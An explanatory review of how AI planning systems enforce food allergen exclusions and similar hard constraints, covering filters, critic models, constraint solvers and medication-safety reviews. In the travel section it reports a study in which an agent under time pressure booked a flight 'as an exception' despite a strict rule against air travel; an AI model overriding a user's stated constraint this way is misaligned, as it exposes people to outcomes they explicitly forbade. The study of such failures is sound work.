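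Models can treat a banned ingredient as a banned word even when no program blocks the word. *CL-bench* (2026) includes a cooking assistant with an absolute ban on peanuts and dairy. When a user asked for an oxtail macaroni cheese, GPT-5.2 refused to develop a recipe with dairy. It then gave advice on the oxtail and the pasta, and offered to help choose the cheese "without naming or measuring cheese". The benchmark's commentary treats the ban as satisfied and faults the answer for not providing a dairy-free recipe. The model did mostly keep dairy out of its own instructions, but the user was already planning to add cheese, and someone who followed the advice would probably have served a dish full of it.

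*ContextGuard* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a better answer to a similar request, in which the same assistant was asked for a quick peanut butter pie. A draft by Qwen3.5-4B began "I can't include peanuts or dairy" and used sunflower seed butter instead. A block on the names of the excluded foods would have prevented the draft from saying that it was leaving them out.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, found signs that a forbidden idea can still influence a model's text when the word for it is absent. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe scenes without mentioning a particular thing. None of the descriptions they analysed named it, compared with 10% when there was no ban, but they report excluding texts that broke the ban, so the zero may not be a fair measure of compliance. The descriptions written under the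 ban were also slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden thing. The shift was small, and closeness in meaning is harmless in most recipes, since sunflower seed butter is close to peanut butter too, but the result is a reason not to treat the absence of a word as proof that the substance is absent.

Constrained decoding is more promising if the program restricts ingredients to an approved list. The model would write each recipe in a fixed format, with one field for ingredients and another for notes. In the ingredients field, the program would allow only items that someone had checked for peanut. This would keep "groundnut paste" and "satay sauce" out of that field even if nobody had thought to forbid them, and the notes could still warn about peanut in shop-bought sauces. None of these studies tested such a system on allergies. The model could still write "serve with satay sauce" in the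 cooking steps, and a mistake in the approved list would affect every menu that used it.

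## Recipes passed through a rule filter and a second model

A language model can't add peanut partway through a satay recipe if it doesn't write the recipe. In *Nutrient-Aware Personalized Meal Recommendation Using Structured Food Knowledge and Constraint Verification*, Fu, Cai and colleagues (2026) built CARE v2.0, which picks from a database of 400,000 existing recipes. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, interprets the request, and ordinary programs search and filter the recipes. A language model can then review the best candidates as an optional last step.

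### One request in four steps

Suppose a user asks for "a quick noodle dinner, no nuts".

1. The small model turns the request into a structured object, with fields for the type of meal, the diet, required and forbidden ingredients, and nutrient targets. Here it should enter "dinner" as the meal and "nuts" as a forbidden ingredient.
2. A program searches the database by keyword and by similarity of meaning. It also follows a network of links between health ideas, ingredients and recipes, which leads from "immune-boosting" to ginger and garlic but has little to offer for "no nuts". The search formulas score recipes against the user's original wording, so the word "nuts" may even attract recipes that contain them.
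3. A second small network re-scores the top 200 recipes for relevance, and a fixed rule discards any that contain a forbidden ingredient. The program ranks the rest by relevance and nutrition.
4. In high-precision mode, a language model that Fu and colleagues call the critic reads the ingredients and cooking steps of the five best recipes. It passes or fails each one and gives a reason. It also receives the original request, so it can notice an exclusion that the first step missed.

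The first three steps take about 0.18 seconds, and the critic brings the total to about three seconds. Reviewing 35 dishes one request at a time would take under two minutes, which hardly matters to someone planning a week of meals.

These are five invented candidates for the noodle dinner:

| Recipe | What its entry contains | Rule filter | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad thai | "Chopped peanuts" | Discards it | Never sees it |
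| Chicken noodles | "Satay sauce" | Passes it, unless the program knows what satay contains | Can catch it from general knowledge |
| Chilli noodles | No nuts in the ingredient list, but the last step is "scatter over the cashews" | Passes it | Can catch it by reading the steps |
| Squash noodles | "Butternut squash" | Should pass it, but a search for "nut" would discard it | Should pass it |
| Curried noodles | "Mustard powder", from a batch contaminated with peanut | Passes it | Passes it |

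Fu and colleagues give the example of a recipe with peanuts, which the rule discards when the forbidden list contains "nuts". They don't explain how the program identifies peanuts as nuts. A search for the letters "nut" would find peanuts but miss almonds and cashews, so the rule needs a list of the foods in each category.

Fu and colleagues attribute much of the system's safety to having the rule discard recipes before the language model reviews them. In *KERL* (2025), a rival system, a model chooses the recipes. The paper includes examples in which the model recommended an unsuitable recipe, and one in which it recommended a recipe that wasn't among its candidates.

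### What the scores measure

The researchers tested constraint satisfaction on 50 "safety-critical" queries with strict exclusions such as "No nuts", and ran the test five times.

| System | Constraint satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B alone | 32.9% |
| Search by similarity of meaning | 45.0% |
| Keyword search | 60.5% |
| CARE v1.0, an earlier version | 72.0% |
| CARE v2.0 without the critic | 85.0% |
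| CARE v2.0 with the critic | 98.5% |

Fu and colleagues don't say who or what judged whether a recipe satisfied the constraint. They can't have scored each query as pass or fail, because an average over 50 queries and five runs would move in steps of 0.4 percentage points, so it could be 98.4% or 98.8% but not 98.5%. Scoring each of the top five recipes separately would fit the figures, but so would many other methods.

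The rise from 32.9% to 85.0% isn't all due to the rule. Keyword search has no rule for exclusions and still reached 60.5%, a gain of more than half that rise, presumably because any given allergen is absent from most recipes. The model alone also tended to invent recipes that weren't in the database, and it's unclear how the researchers scored those. They tested the system with individual components removed, but they never removed the filter, and they measured only how well the results fitted vague requests.

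The paper calls the filter "a reliable safety guarantee" but doesn't explain why 15% of results produced without the critic broke the constraint, or give any examples of these failures. The rule behaves the same way every time, so the fault probably lies in the forbidden list, the recipe entry or the program's list of ingredient names. Some of the test's constraints may also have been impossible to enforce with an ingredient rule.

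Adding the critic cut the violation rate from 15% to 1.5%, so roughly one in ten of the unsafe recipes got past it. The critic seems to be a 1.5-billion-parameter model, since Fu and colleagues describe the whole pipeline as that size, and this would be an impressive result for such a small model. Checking one recipe against one rule is easier than recommending a safe recipe from memory, so the result is plausible.

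A separate evaluation with 20 people adds little evidence about safety. According to the method description, participants rated dietary safety on a five-point scale, but the published results cover only relevance, healthiness, feasibility, creativity and overall satisfaction.

### How nuts get past the filter

CARE's results don't show which failures made up the 15%. This kind of filter can miss an allergen in at least four ways, and other sources have examples of each.

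*The program extracts the wrong exclusion.* A parent might write, "My daughter carries an EpiPen because of cashews. Any ideas for a quick noodle dinner?" The message contains no explicit rule, so the small model could leave the forbidden list empty. When the language model is offline, CARE falls back on matching the request to the nearest of a set of common intents. "A quick noodle dinner, no nuts" might match "quick dinner" and lose the exclusion. The fallback may have run during the tests, because Fu and colleagues report an average of 25 milliseconds for the extraction step, which is very fast for a language model writing a structured object. They don't report how often the fallback ran or how accurately the model extracted exclusions.

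Larger models are good at this kind of translation when the database can express the condition. In *Evaluation of LLMs in retrieving food and nutritional context for RAG systems*, Požarnik Vavken, Eftimov and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, turn 150 questions into filters for a database of over 32,000 foods. The F1 score was at least 0.99 for conditions such as "more than 12 g of fats". It dropped to about 0.4 for questions the filter format couldn't express, such as which chicken products have more protein than cholesterol. These questions were about nutrients, but an allergic user's request for "nothing that may contain nuts" would cause the same problem in a recipe database with no field for label warnings.

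When the models produced an invalid filter, the program by Požarnik Vavken and colleagues searched by food group instead, and if that failed, by similarity alone. This fallback is reasonable for someone researching nutrients, but for someone with an allergy, an error message would be safer than a search that drops the exclusion without warning.

Even if the model correctly extracts "nuts", the program still has to decide which foods count as nuts. US labelling rules treat peanuts and tree nuts as separate allergens, so a filter that reads "nuts" as "tree nuts" would allow peanut satay. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) removed coconut, chestnut and ten other foods from its list of tree nuts that are major allergens, according to FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A program that follows the new list would allow chestnuts for someone who asked for no nuts, while one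 that follows the old list would reject every coconut curry. The safest solution is to ask the user which nuts to exclude.

*The ingredient has another name.* A filter that looked for "peanut" in recipe titles would miss the peanut butter in "Ants on a Log (Celery with PB and Raisins)", one of CARE's sample recommendations for a "kid-friendly snack". That recommendation wasn't an error, because the request had no exclusion. *A Rich Recipe Representation as Plan to Support Expressive Multi Modal Queries* (2022) describes a list of 17 allergen classes that lacked many ingredient names. The researchers connected missing words such as "yolk" to "egg" by similarity of meaning. This finds some synonyms, but similarity is a poor test of what a food contains, since almond milk and cow's milk are similar too.

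A language model can also split compound ingredients into their parts before the filter runs, although models in the test on 15 meal plans tended to miss oils and seasonings. Some labels don't give enough information to identify the parts. For example, the FDA allows a manufacturer to list a natural coconut flavour as "natural flavor".

*The database entry is incomplete.* *Leveraging Wikipedia and a Large Language Model to Develop a Knowledge Resource* built a list of foods and their allergens partly from Wikipedia's main-ingredient field, which was sometimes empty. Its entry for hot dog listed a sausage "and a bun", without mentioning wheat. The database of Brazilian packaged foods described in *Assessing nutritional composition and ingredients of packaged foods in Brazil* kept products with no ingredient list. A filter that searches ingredient lists for nuts would pass such a product even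 if it contained them.

A program can treat missing information as a reason to reject a food. The meal planner in *From Prediction to Intervention* (2026) rejects any meal with a food that isn't in its database, because it can't verify the calories. *Nutrition Data Infrastructure for the AI Era* (2026) describes a search tool that returns "unsupported" when it has no good match, instead of returning the nearest food. An allergen filter needs the same behaviour, or it may match "satay sauce" to "soy sauce", the closest entry, and wrongly treat it as peanut-free.

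Checking the ingredients in advance is feasible because recipes share most of them. Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026), in *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*, extrapolate from 233 recipes that 5,000 would use only about 950 different ingredients. At one minute each, a person could check all of these ingredients for nuts in about 16 hours.

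Izzard and colleagues had GPT-5-mini fill in the data instead. They asked it each question several times, checked the answers for consistency and, where needed, checked them against the web. On 30 ingredients, this method got 98.4% of yes-or-no properties right, such as whether an ingredient is halal. If it were equally accurate on allergens, about 15 of the 950 ingredients would have the wrong entry for nuts, and each mistake would affect every recipe with that ingredient. Repeating a question doesn't catch every error, because the model can give the same wrong answer each time.

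*The food is contaminated.* In September 2024, the UK's Food Standards Agency warned people with a peanut allergy to avoid all foods containing mustard, which might have been contaminated with peanut (*Peanut Contamination of Mustard Ingredients*). By 11 November, companies had recalled 265 products from 51 brands, according to Food Standards Scotland's *Mustard ingredients and peanut contamination* (2024). A recipe that included mustard powder could be complete and correctly labelled and still be dangerous. Fu and colleagues write that the critic checks for the risk of cross-contamination, but its only input is the recipe. A program would need a feed of current recalls to catch a case like this.

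*IgE-mediated cocoa allergy* cites tests in which 17% of chocolate products with no statement about peanut contained 9 to 170 micrograms of it per gram. At the top of that range, a 50 g bar has 8.5 mg of peanut, more than the 6 mg dose that researchers expected to cause a reaction in 5% of allergic people. All the products labelled "peanut-free" tested negative, so a recipe that specifies peanut-free chocolate is safer than one that lists only "chocolate".

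*Immuno-PCR in the Analysis of Food Contaminants* cites a study of adults with food allergies in which 37% of accidental reactions involved a suspected allergen that the label didn't list as an ingredient or mention in a warning. Even a perfect ingredient filter would not have prevented those reactions.

### A weekly menu at 98.5%

If CARE v2.0 chose all 35 dishes for a week and each had an independent 1.5% chance of breaking the exclusion, 41% of menus would contain at least one violation (1 − 0.985³⁵), compared with 99.7% without the critic.

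These violations will probably cluster, because a program that lacks information about what satay contains will make the same mistake with every satay recipe. A 1.5% violation rate could affect anywhere from 1.5% to 52.5% of menus, depending on how the violations are distributed among them.

The earlier target of one violation in 35,000 dishes is about 500 times stricter than 1.5%. To meet it when 15% of the recipes that pass the filter are unsafe, the critic could miss only about one in 5,000 of the unsafe ones. If a better filter reduced that share to 0.1%, the critic could miss one in 35, which is much more realistic. A developer would therefore gain more from improving the filter's ingredient list than from slightly improving the critic, especially since the filter and critic may fail on the same recipes.

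The 98.5% is very uncertain. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 50 queries would be compatible with a true violation rate of 6%. The five runs used the same queries, so they don't count as 250 independent trials. Fu and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.9 points, but this measures how much the score varied between runs, not how much it would change with 50 other queries.

The comparison with a model working alone is also weak, because Qwen2.5-1.5B is tiny by current standards. Fu and colleagues write that CARE matches or exceeds the safety of much larger models reported elsewhere, but they didn't test any. In the planning test by Xie and colleagues, a system that first removed forbidden recipes did better than GPT-5.4 without a filter. The tests differ too much to compare their scores directly, but both suggest that filtering helps.

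CARE's task is also easier than writing a weekly plan. It answers one request at a time from human-written recipes and has no memory of earlier requests. A developer would have to add something else, such as a constraint solver, to turn its recommendations into a varied week within a budget. If a language model then adapted the recipes, for example to use up leftovers, it could add an allergen after the filter had run.

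### Missed allergens and false alarms

A critic that rejected every recipe would never miss an allergen, so a useful test also has to count false alarms. Fu and colleagues don't report how many safe recipes the filter or the critic rejected, or how often a user was left with no recipe.

No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to report both how often language models miss allergens in recipes and how often they raise false alarms. An older test, *Hybrid consistency and plausibility verification of product data according to FIC* (2021), used small neural networks to predict allergens from the ingredient lists of packaged foods. The best networks were right about milk in 96.9% of cases, soybeans in 97.1% and gluten in 95.3%. The researchers chose between methods by counting a missed allergen as three times as bad as a false alarm, which is far too low a weight for someone at risk of anaphylaxis.

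The prompt can affect whether a model misses more unsuitable foods or wrongly flags more suitable ones. Ase, Borowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Real-World Nutrition Assessment*, had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 classify 1,992 foods from a Polish care home as healthy or unhealthy. The models agreed with two experts on 90% to 94% of the foods. With a detailed prompt, they caught nearly all the unhealthy foods but wrongly flagged more healthy ones, while with a simpler prompt they were more accurate overall. For an allergen check, the detailed prompt would be the better choice despite its lower accuracy.

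A test also needs correct answers to compare the checker with. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) is mainly about X-rays but includes a test on six allergens with a sample of 8,000 recipes. The test counts an allergen as present only if the ingredient list names it, so a recipe with mayonnaise could count as egg-free, and a checker that correctly flagged the egg would be marked wrong. *Investigating the Ability of Large Language Models to Analyze Recipes for Diabetes* (2026) is closer to the critic's task, because models read full recipes and answer yes or no with a short reason. But unlike the presence of an allergen, suitability for diabetes is often a matter of degree and portion size.

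False alarms usually do little harm in a system like CARE. If the filter wrongly rejects one noodle recipe, thousands of others remain, whereas wrongly rejecting a drug can leave a patient without treatment. The filter can therefore be very strict and discard any recipe with an ingredient it doesn't recognize.

A strict filter would burden some users more than others. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their recipes and nutrition data mostly reflect Western cooking, so the filter would probably reject more West African recipes than Italian ones. A user who asked for mafé without peanuts might get nothing. In that case, the program could show the closest recipe, list the ingredient it couldn't identify, and prompt the user to check the label before cooking.

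## Travel plans built with a constraint solver

A filter can remove unsafe recipes, but it can't arrange the rest into a week of meals that also meets a budget and a calorie target. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), one of the best-known tests of planning under many such conditions, contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days within the US. For each request, an agent searches about four million records of flights, driving routes, restaurants, attractions and lodging, then writes an itinerary.

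A script checks each itinerary against two groups of conditions. The first group has eight "commonsense" conditions that the request doesn't state, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice and respecting a lodging's minimum stay. The second group comes from the request and covers the budget, cuisine, room type, house rules and transport. People wrote a valid plan for every request, so all of them can be met.

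GPT-4-Turbo, the best model tested, produced a fully valid plan for 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests. When the researchers gave it all the information it needed, so it didn't have to search, the rate rose to 4.4%. In that version, its plans met 80.6% of all commonsense conditions and 44.3% of all stated ones, but only 15.2% of the plans met every commonsense condition and 23.1% met every stated one.

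GPT-4-Turbo followed the two transport exclusions, "no flight" and "no self-driving", more reliably than any other stated condition. On the hardest requests, it met 77.5% of the transport exclusions and 25.1% of the budgets. A model can apply "no flight" one leg at a time, but the budget depends on every choice in the plan.

### What models manage in 2026

Newer models do much better but still fail often. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 800 travel tasks built on an invented database. GPT-5.6 produced a fully valid plan for 46.2% of the 533 solvable tasks, and the median model did so for 6.6%. The test didn't include any Claude models, and stronger models have come out since.

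GPT-5.6 failed mostly on needs that the traveller hadn't stated. A request might mention small children and leave the agent to work out which hotel facilities the family needs. GPT-5.6 missed at least one such need in 53.7% of the tasks that had any, but it passed every other kind of check at least 86.7% of the time. Working out that a person with hyperthyroidism shouldn't eat kelp soup is a similar problem.

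Outside travel, models also meet individual conditions more often than they meet all of a plan's conditions together. In *PlanningBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting passed 92.35% of individual checks but passed every check in only 63.17% of tasks.

*AutoRefine* (Qiu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.6-terra, on TravelPlanner. As an ordinary agent with search tools, the model solved 34.4% of 180 requests. The paper's system then compared failed and successful attempts at other requests and wrote rules, procedures and small helper agents for the model to use. One helper must check every available lodging against the group's size, the house rules and the cost before it can report success. With these additions, the same model solved 80.6%.

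### Translating the request for a solver

A *constraint solver* is a program that searches for a solution meeting every formally stated condition, or proves that none exists. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, combined a language model with a solver called Z3, which handles logical statements mixed with arithmetic. Their system works in four steps:

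1. The language model reads the request and writes instructions in plain English for stating it formally. For a three-day trip, one instruction is to put the first journey on the first day and the last journey on the last day.
2. The model turns each instruction into computer code, which looks up the flights, restaurants and lodging and passes the conditions to the solver.
3. The solver searches for a combination of choices that meets all the conditions.
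4. The model writes the solution out as an itinerary.

The system produced a valid plan for 93.9% of the 1,000 test requests with Claude 3 Opus as the language model and for 90.2% with GPT-4. The GPT-4 rate rose to 97.0% when the model first copied the key facts of the request into a fixed form. With GPT-4, a plan took about four minutes and cost $0.74, and the model took far longer to write the code than the solver took to search. The solver hit its 30-minute limit on 1.3% of requests.

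Hao and colleagues argue that a language model loses track of conditions when it plans, while a solver can handle any number of them but needs the model to interpret a request written in ordinary language.

### Proposing plans until one passes

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) object to using language models only to translate problems for a solver. A solver can use only the conditions that its formal language can express, and its search can take a very long time. They also think this approach wastes the model's broad, if unreliable, knowledge of what plans usually look like.

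In their alternative, LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a complete plan, and outside checkers each test it for a different kind of fault. If a checker finds an error, the program adds it to the prompt and the model tries again. This repeats until a plan passes every check or the attempts run out.

A checker is *sound* if it never passes a plan that breaks its condition. If all the checkers are sound, every plan that comes out of the loop meets their conditions, however poor the model's earlier proposals were. The loop can still fail to find a plan that exists, because finding one depends on what the model proposes. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) makes both points. This trade-off suits an exclusion, because failing to produce a menu is much safer than producing one with peanut in it.

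Kambhampati and colleagues based their case for outside checking on the failures of models at the time. Claude 3 Opus solved 59% of 600 puzzles about stacking blocks, but none when the researchers replaced the names of the objects and actions with misleading ones. This change doesn't affect conventional planning programs. The researchers concluded that the models were recalling similar plans instead of working out new ones, and that they couldn't reliably check their own plans either.

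The claim in the paper's title is hard to defend now that GPT-5.6 completes nearly half of TREK's solvable tasks with only search tools and a travel-time calculator. But even a model that plans well needs an outside checker if it still fails on some requests.

These are the main results on TravelPlanner, all for sets of 180 requests except possibly those for LLM-Modulo, which Hao and colleagues quote from earlier work:

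| System | Language model | Fully valid plans |
|---|---|---|
| Model given all the information | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.4% |
| Model given all the information | o1-preview | 10.0% |
| LLM-Modulo | GPT-4-Turbo | 20% |
| LLM-Modulo | o1-preview | 65% |
| Translation and solver (Hao and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 93.3% |
| Model with search tools | GPT-5.6-terra | 34.4% |
| Learned rules and helpers (Qiu and colleagues) | GPT-5.6-terra | 80.6% |

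A system can also score high without a solver. *TriFlow* (2025), which builds a plan in stages with GPT-4o and then refines it in up to eight rounds, reached 91.1%.

The table makes models working alone look worse than they are, because TravelPlanner tests conditions that the request doesn't state. Hao and colleagues' examples show how to encode those conditions, including the ban on repeated restaurants, whereas a model working alone isn't given them. Some of the solver's advantage therefore comes from being supplied with the test's rules. Qiu and colleagues' system learned many of the same rules from its failures, which probably explains part of its gain.

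An exclusion is one of the easier conditions for a loop like LLM-Modulo to enforce. A long menu is less likely than a short one to pass on the first attempt, but the checker can identify the unsafe dish and the model can replace just that one. Going over budget is harder to fix this way, because a cheaper dish may break the calorie target.

### A meal plan in zeros and ones

The same approach works for meals. Suppose a user with a peanut allergy wants three different dinners with 1,700 to 1,900 calories in total, as cheaply as possible, and the program has five dishes to choose from:

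| Dish | Calories | Cost | Contains peanut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken satay | 650 | £2.00 | Yes |
| Lentil soup | 400 | £1.00 | No |
| Salmon with rice | 700 | £4.00 | No |
| Vegetable chilli | 550 | £1.50 | No |
| Tomato pasta | 600 | £1.20 | No |

The program creates one variable for each pairing of a day and a dish, 15 in all. The variable x(day, dish) is 1 if the plan serves that dish on that day and 0 if it doesn't. Mathematicians call a problem of this kind a 0/1 programme. The request becomes four conditions and a goal:

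- One dinner a day: for each day, the five variables add up to 1.
- No repeats: for each dish, the three variables add up to at most 1.
- No peanut: x(day, dish) = 0 for every day and every dish that contains peanut.
- Calories: the sum of calories(dish) × x(day, dish) over all 15 pairings is between 1,700 and 1,900.
- Goal: make the sum of cost(dish) × x(day, dish) as small as possible.

Two sets of peanut-free dinners fall within the calorie range. Soup, salmon and pasta have 1,700 calories and cost £6.20, while salmon, chilli and pasta have 1,850 and cost £6.70. The solver returns the cheaper set. (Hao and colleagues point out that solvers designed for linear sums like these are likely to be faster than Z3.)

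The peanut condition fixes the satay variable at 0 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. A plan for a month would have 30 such variables, all fixed at 0. A combination that includes satay isn't a solution, so the solver can't return it, however long the plan is or however many other conditions the user adds. Because the item-level violation rate is zero, the plan-level rate is zero too. This guarantee holds only if the last column of the table is correct.

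Fixing a dish's variables at 0 has the same effect as deleting the dish from the list, so for a single allergen, a solver is no safer than a filter using the same table. The solver's advantage is that it can meet the budget and calorie target without weakening the exclusion. It can also exclude combinations, which a filter on single items can't. For example, if two drugs interact, the condition x(drug A) + x(drug B) ≤ 1 allows either one but not both. The program needs one such condition for each interacting pair.

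### When the exclusion doesn't reach the solver

The solver only enforces the conditions that the language model gives it. If the model leaves out "no peanut" when it translates the request, the cheapest plan becomes satay, chilli and pasta, at 1,800 calories and £4.70. The solver picks the satay because it is part of the cheapest combination. A lost exclusion is therefore especially dangerous when the forbidden food is cheap or otherwise helps to meet the goal, as peanuts would in a cheap, high-protein plan.

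Hao and colleagues saw this happen in a different task, in which the system had to pick coloured blocks with the highest total score. The task description included a rule against picking the same block twice. In two of 25 cases, GPT-4o left this rule out of the code, so the solver picked the same high-scoring blocks repeatedly.

The TravelPlanner results give a rough idea of how often the model mistranslates a request into code. With Claude 3 Opus, the system delivered a plan for 95.4% of the test requests and a valid plan for 93.9%, which means 15 invalid plans per 1,000 requests. The figure was 13 with GPT-4 and 21 with Mistral Large, a weaker model. The solver satisfies every condition in the code, so most of the invalid plans probably resulted from a condition that was missing from the code or stated wrongly. The system more often delivered no plan at all, for 46 requests per 1,000 with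 Claude, but a missing plan can't harm someone with an allergy.

These rates cover all of TravelPlanner's conditions together, so the rate for a single exclusion may be lower. But GPT-4 wrote the requests from a short list of elements, and real users phrase things less predictably. Current models should translate better than 2024 models, but none of the newer studies here measured this.

Translating the request once per plan is safer than deciding dish by dish, even at the same error rate. If the translation loses the peanut exclusion in 1.5% of requests, at most 1.5% of menus contain peanut, regardless of their length. If a model makes mistakes dish by dish, the share of menus with peanut grows with the number of dishes. But when the translation does lose the exclusion, a person could get peanut several times, because nothing in the program then keeps it out of any dish.

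The target of one unsafe menu in 1,000 also becomes more realistic, because the language model can now lose the exclusion once in 1,000 translations and still meet it, provided that the ingredient table is right. Before the solver starts, the user can check a line that reads "Excluded: peanut", which is much easier than checking 35 dishes for hidden peanut. If the user ticks the allergen on a form, the program can write the condition itself, and the language model doesn't have to translate anything.

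A form doesn't help with an exclusion that the user doesn't know about. GPT-5.6's main weakness in TREK was recognizing unstated needs, and a solver can't correct that. Unless someone enters a constraint that a diagnosis rules out kelp, the solver treats kelp like any other food. Bad data causes a similar problem. Hao and colleagues warn that their system can't detect unsafe or incorrect information in its database.

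### When no plan meets every condition

Suppose the user also sets a limit of £5 for the three dinners. The cheapest valid plan costs £6.20, so the solver proves that no plan exists. Many solvers can also return an *unsatisfiable core*, a set of conditions that can't all hold together. In this case, the core consists of the £5 limit, the 1,700-calorie minimum, the ban on repeats and the peanut exclusion. Changing any one of them makes a plan possible:

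| Change | Cheapest plan | Calories | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit to £6.20 | Soup, salmon, pasta | 1,700 | £6.20 |
| Lower the minimum to 1,550 calories | Soup, chilli, pasta | 1,550 | £3.70 |
| Allow repeats | Pasta three times | 1,800 | £3.60 |
| Allow peanut | Satay, chilli, pasta | 1,800 | £4.70 |

The solver has no information about which change would be dangerous. Allowing peanut even looks attractive, since it leaves the budget, calorie and variety requirements unchanged. The developer therefore has to mark the exclusion as one the program may never relax. The explanation should still mention the exclusion, so that the user understands why £5 isn't enough, but the program should offer only the other three changes.

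In Hao and colleagues' system, the language model and the user make this choice together. The model reads the core, looks up more information and suggests a change, which the user can accept or refuse. For example, when no flight connected two cities, it suggested a different destination. The researchers tested this on 39 impossible requests for Christmas trips, using simulated users who each refused to change one kind of condition.

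Within ten rounds, the system found a workable trip for 89.7% of the requests if the user accepted every suggestion, but for only 59.0% if the user wouldn't change the budget. The average across simulated users was 78.6%, compared with 25.2% without the solver. Protecting a condition can therefore leave more users without a plan, which is acceptable when the condition excludes an allergen. Relying on users to refuse unsafe changes is also risky, because a user who accepts every suggestion has no protected conditions.

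Agents that work without a solver may relax a condition on their own. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, describe an agent that had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. under a strict rule against air travel. It found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, then decided to book a flight "as an exception", although it had noted the rule. When the request didn't stress urgency, the agent instead explained that no permitted route was available.

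Under high pressure, GPT-4o met fewer of the safety conditions (55%, down from 71% under low pressure) but reached its goal in more tasks (69%, up from 61%). Stating the rules more prominently didn't help, and neither did asking the model to criticize its own plan. Keeping the urgent messages away from the part of the system that made the decisions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score under high pressure from 47% to 56%, but hardly changed GPT-4o's.

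Jiang and Tang also had a verifier audit each plan before the agent acted on it, but this improved results by only 3.2% in preliminary tests. A sound checker with the power to stop a booking would have prevented every prohibited flight, so the verifier must have missed violations or lacked that power. The small gain is therefore weak evidence against outside checking.

Newer models are better at recognizing impossible requests. TREK includes 267, in which the named hotel doesn't exist, no flight serves a required route, or the budget is too low. GPT-5.6 refused and gave the right reason in 97.0% of these cases, while the weakest model did so in 23.2%. None of these requests put a safety rule in conflict with an urgent goal, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.6 would have booked the flight to Tokyo.

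The same mistake can happen in a program with a solver if its developer treats "no plan exists" as an error to work around. If the program then has the language model write the menu directly, the user gets a menu without the solver's guarantee and may not be able to tell. The safer response is to show the conflict and wait for the user to change the budget, the calories or the ban on repeats.

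## A model that reviews real patients' medicines

A constraint solver can enforce an exclusion only if someone has stated it formally. That is often difficult in medicine, because the same drug can be dangerous for one patient and worth the risk for another with the same diagnosis. A language model can instead read the finished plan and look for faults. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on patient records from the UK's National Health Service (NHS). The model reviewed what doctors had already prescribed, whereas RxEval had models choose drugs from a list.

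### 277 patients and one clinician

The records came from a database of 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. They contained diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital visits as dated codes, without the doctors' free-text notes. A program turned each record into a chronological text. The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It had no access to a drug reference or guidelines.

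The prompt required the model to list every clinically significant issue, cite the evidence and propose a specific action that would remove the risk, such as "Stop diltiazem" rather than "Review cardiac medications". It also warned against excessive caution and noted that two prescriptions for the same drug are often deliberate, because together they make up a dose that no single tablet provides.

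Normand and colleagues selected 300 patients from a test set of 200,000. The first 100 were patients whose prescribing broke at least one of ten *prescribing safety indicators*, rules that a database query can check, such as "no beta-blocker for a patient with asthma". Another 100 were similar in age, sex, number of medicines and contact with their doctor, but their prescribing broke none of the rules. They chose the last 100 at random from patients whose prescribing broke none of the rules, half of them flagged by the model and half not. After excluding 23 records with poor data, they had 277 patients.

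One clinician with expertise in medication safety judged all of them, marking each issue and proposed action as right or wrong and noting anything the model had missed. The clinician saw the model's answer while reading the record, which made the clinician more likely to agree with it.

### From an alarm to a correct repair

The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 patients and none in the other 71. The model flagged all 206, a sensitivity of 100%, and correctly passed 59 of the 71, a specificity of 83.1%. The results were much worse for what the model said about the patients it had flagged:

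| What the model got right | Patients | Share of the 206 with a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Something is wrong | 206 | 100% |
| Every issue | 121 | 59% |
| Every issue and the action to take | 71 | 34% |

The model also correctly passed 59 patients who needed no action, which brings its fully correct reviews to 130 out of 277, or 46.9%. The table's figure is lower, at 34%, because it covers only patients who needed action.

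Sensitivity measures only the model's ability to notice that a plan has a fault. Finding every fault and repairing them safely are separate abilities. In 28 patients, everything the model listed was right but it missed something else. Using the safety indicators to check for missed problems depends less on the clinician's opinion. In 52 patients, the clinician agreed that an indicator had found a real problem. The model flagged all 52, but in nine of them (17%) its list didn't include that problem.

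Similarly, a reviewer can reject a weekly menu because of Thursday's satay but overlook the peanut in Saturday's mafé. If a program replaces only the satay, the menu is still unsafe. Discarding the whole menu only requires the reviewer to recognise that it is unsafe. If the program replaces single dishes, the reviewer has to check the whole menu again, because a new dish may contain another allergen.

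The perfect sensitivity is probably an overestimate. A clinician who reads "no issues" may search the record less carefully, and the model's answers varied between runs. When the researchers ran it again, it flagged 96.4% of the patients it had flagged before, but also 37.1% of those it had passed. If the clinician had seen one of these other runs, some of the 59 "correct" passes would have been flagged, and those flags would have been either false alarms or newly discovered problems.

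### Correct facts, wrong advice

Normand and colleagues sorted 178 failures, from 148 patients, into five categories:

| Kind of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without enough information | 51 | Withholding methotrexate without asking the specialist who prescribed it |
| Applying a guideline that didn't suit the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart drugs that a frail 80-year-old had stopped taking |
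| Misunderstanding how UK healthcare works | 30 | Starting insulin for a diabetic who was probably getting it from a hospital |
| Stating something false | 25 | Claiming that a heart drug contained an opioid |
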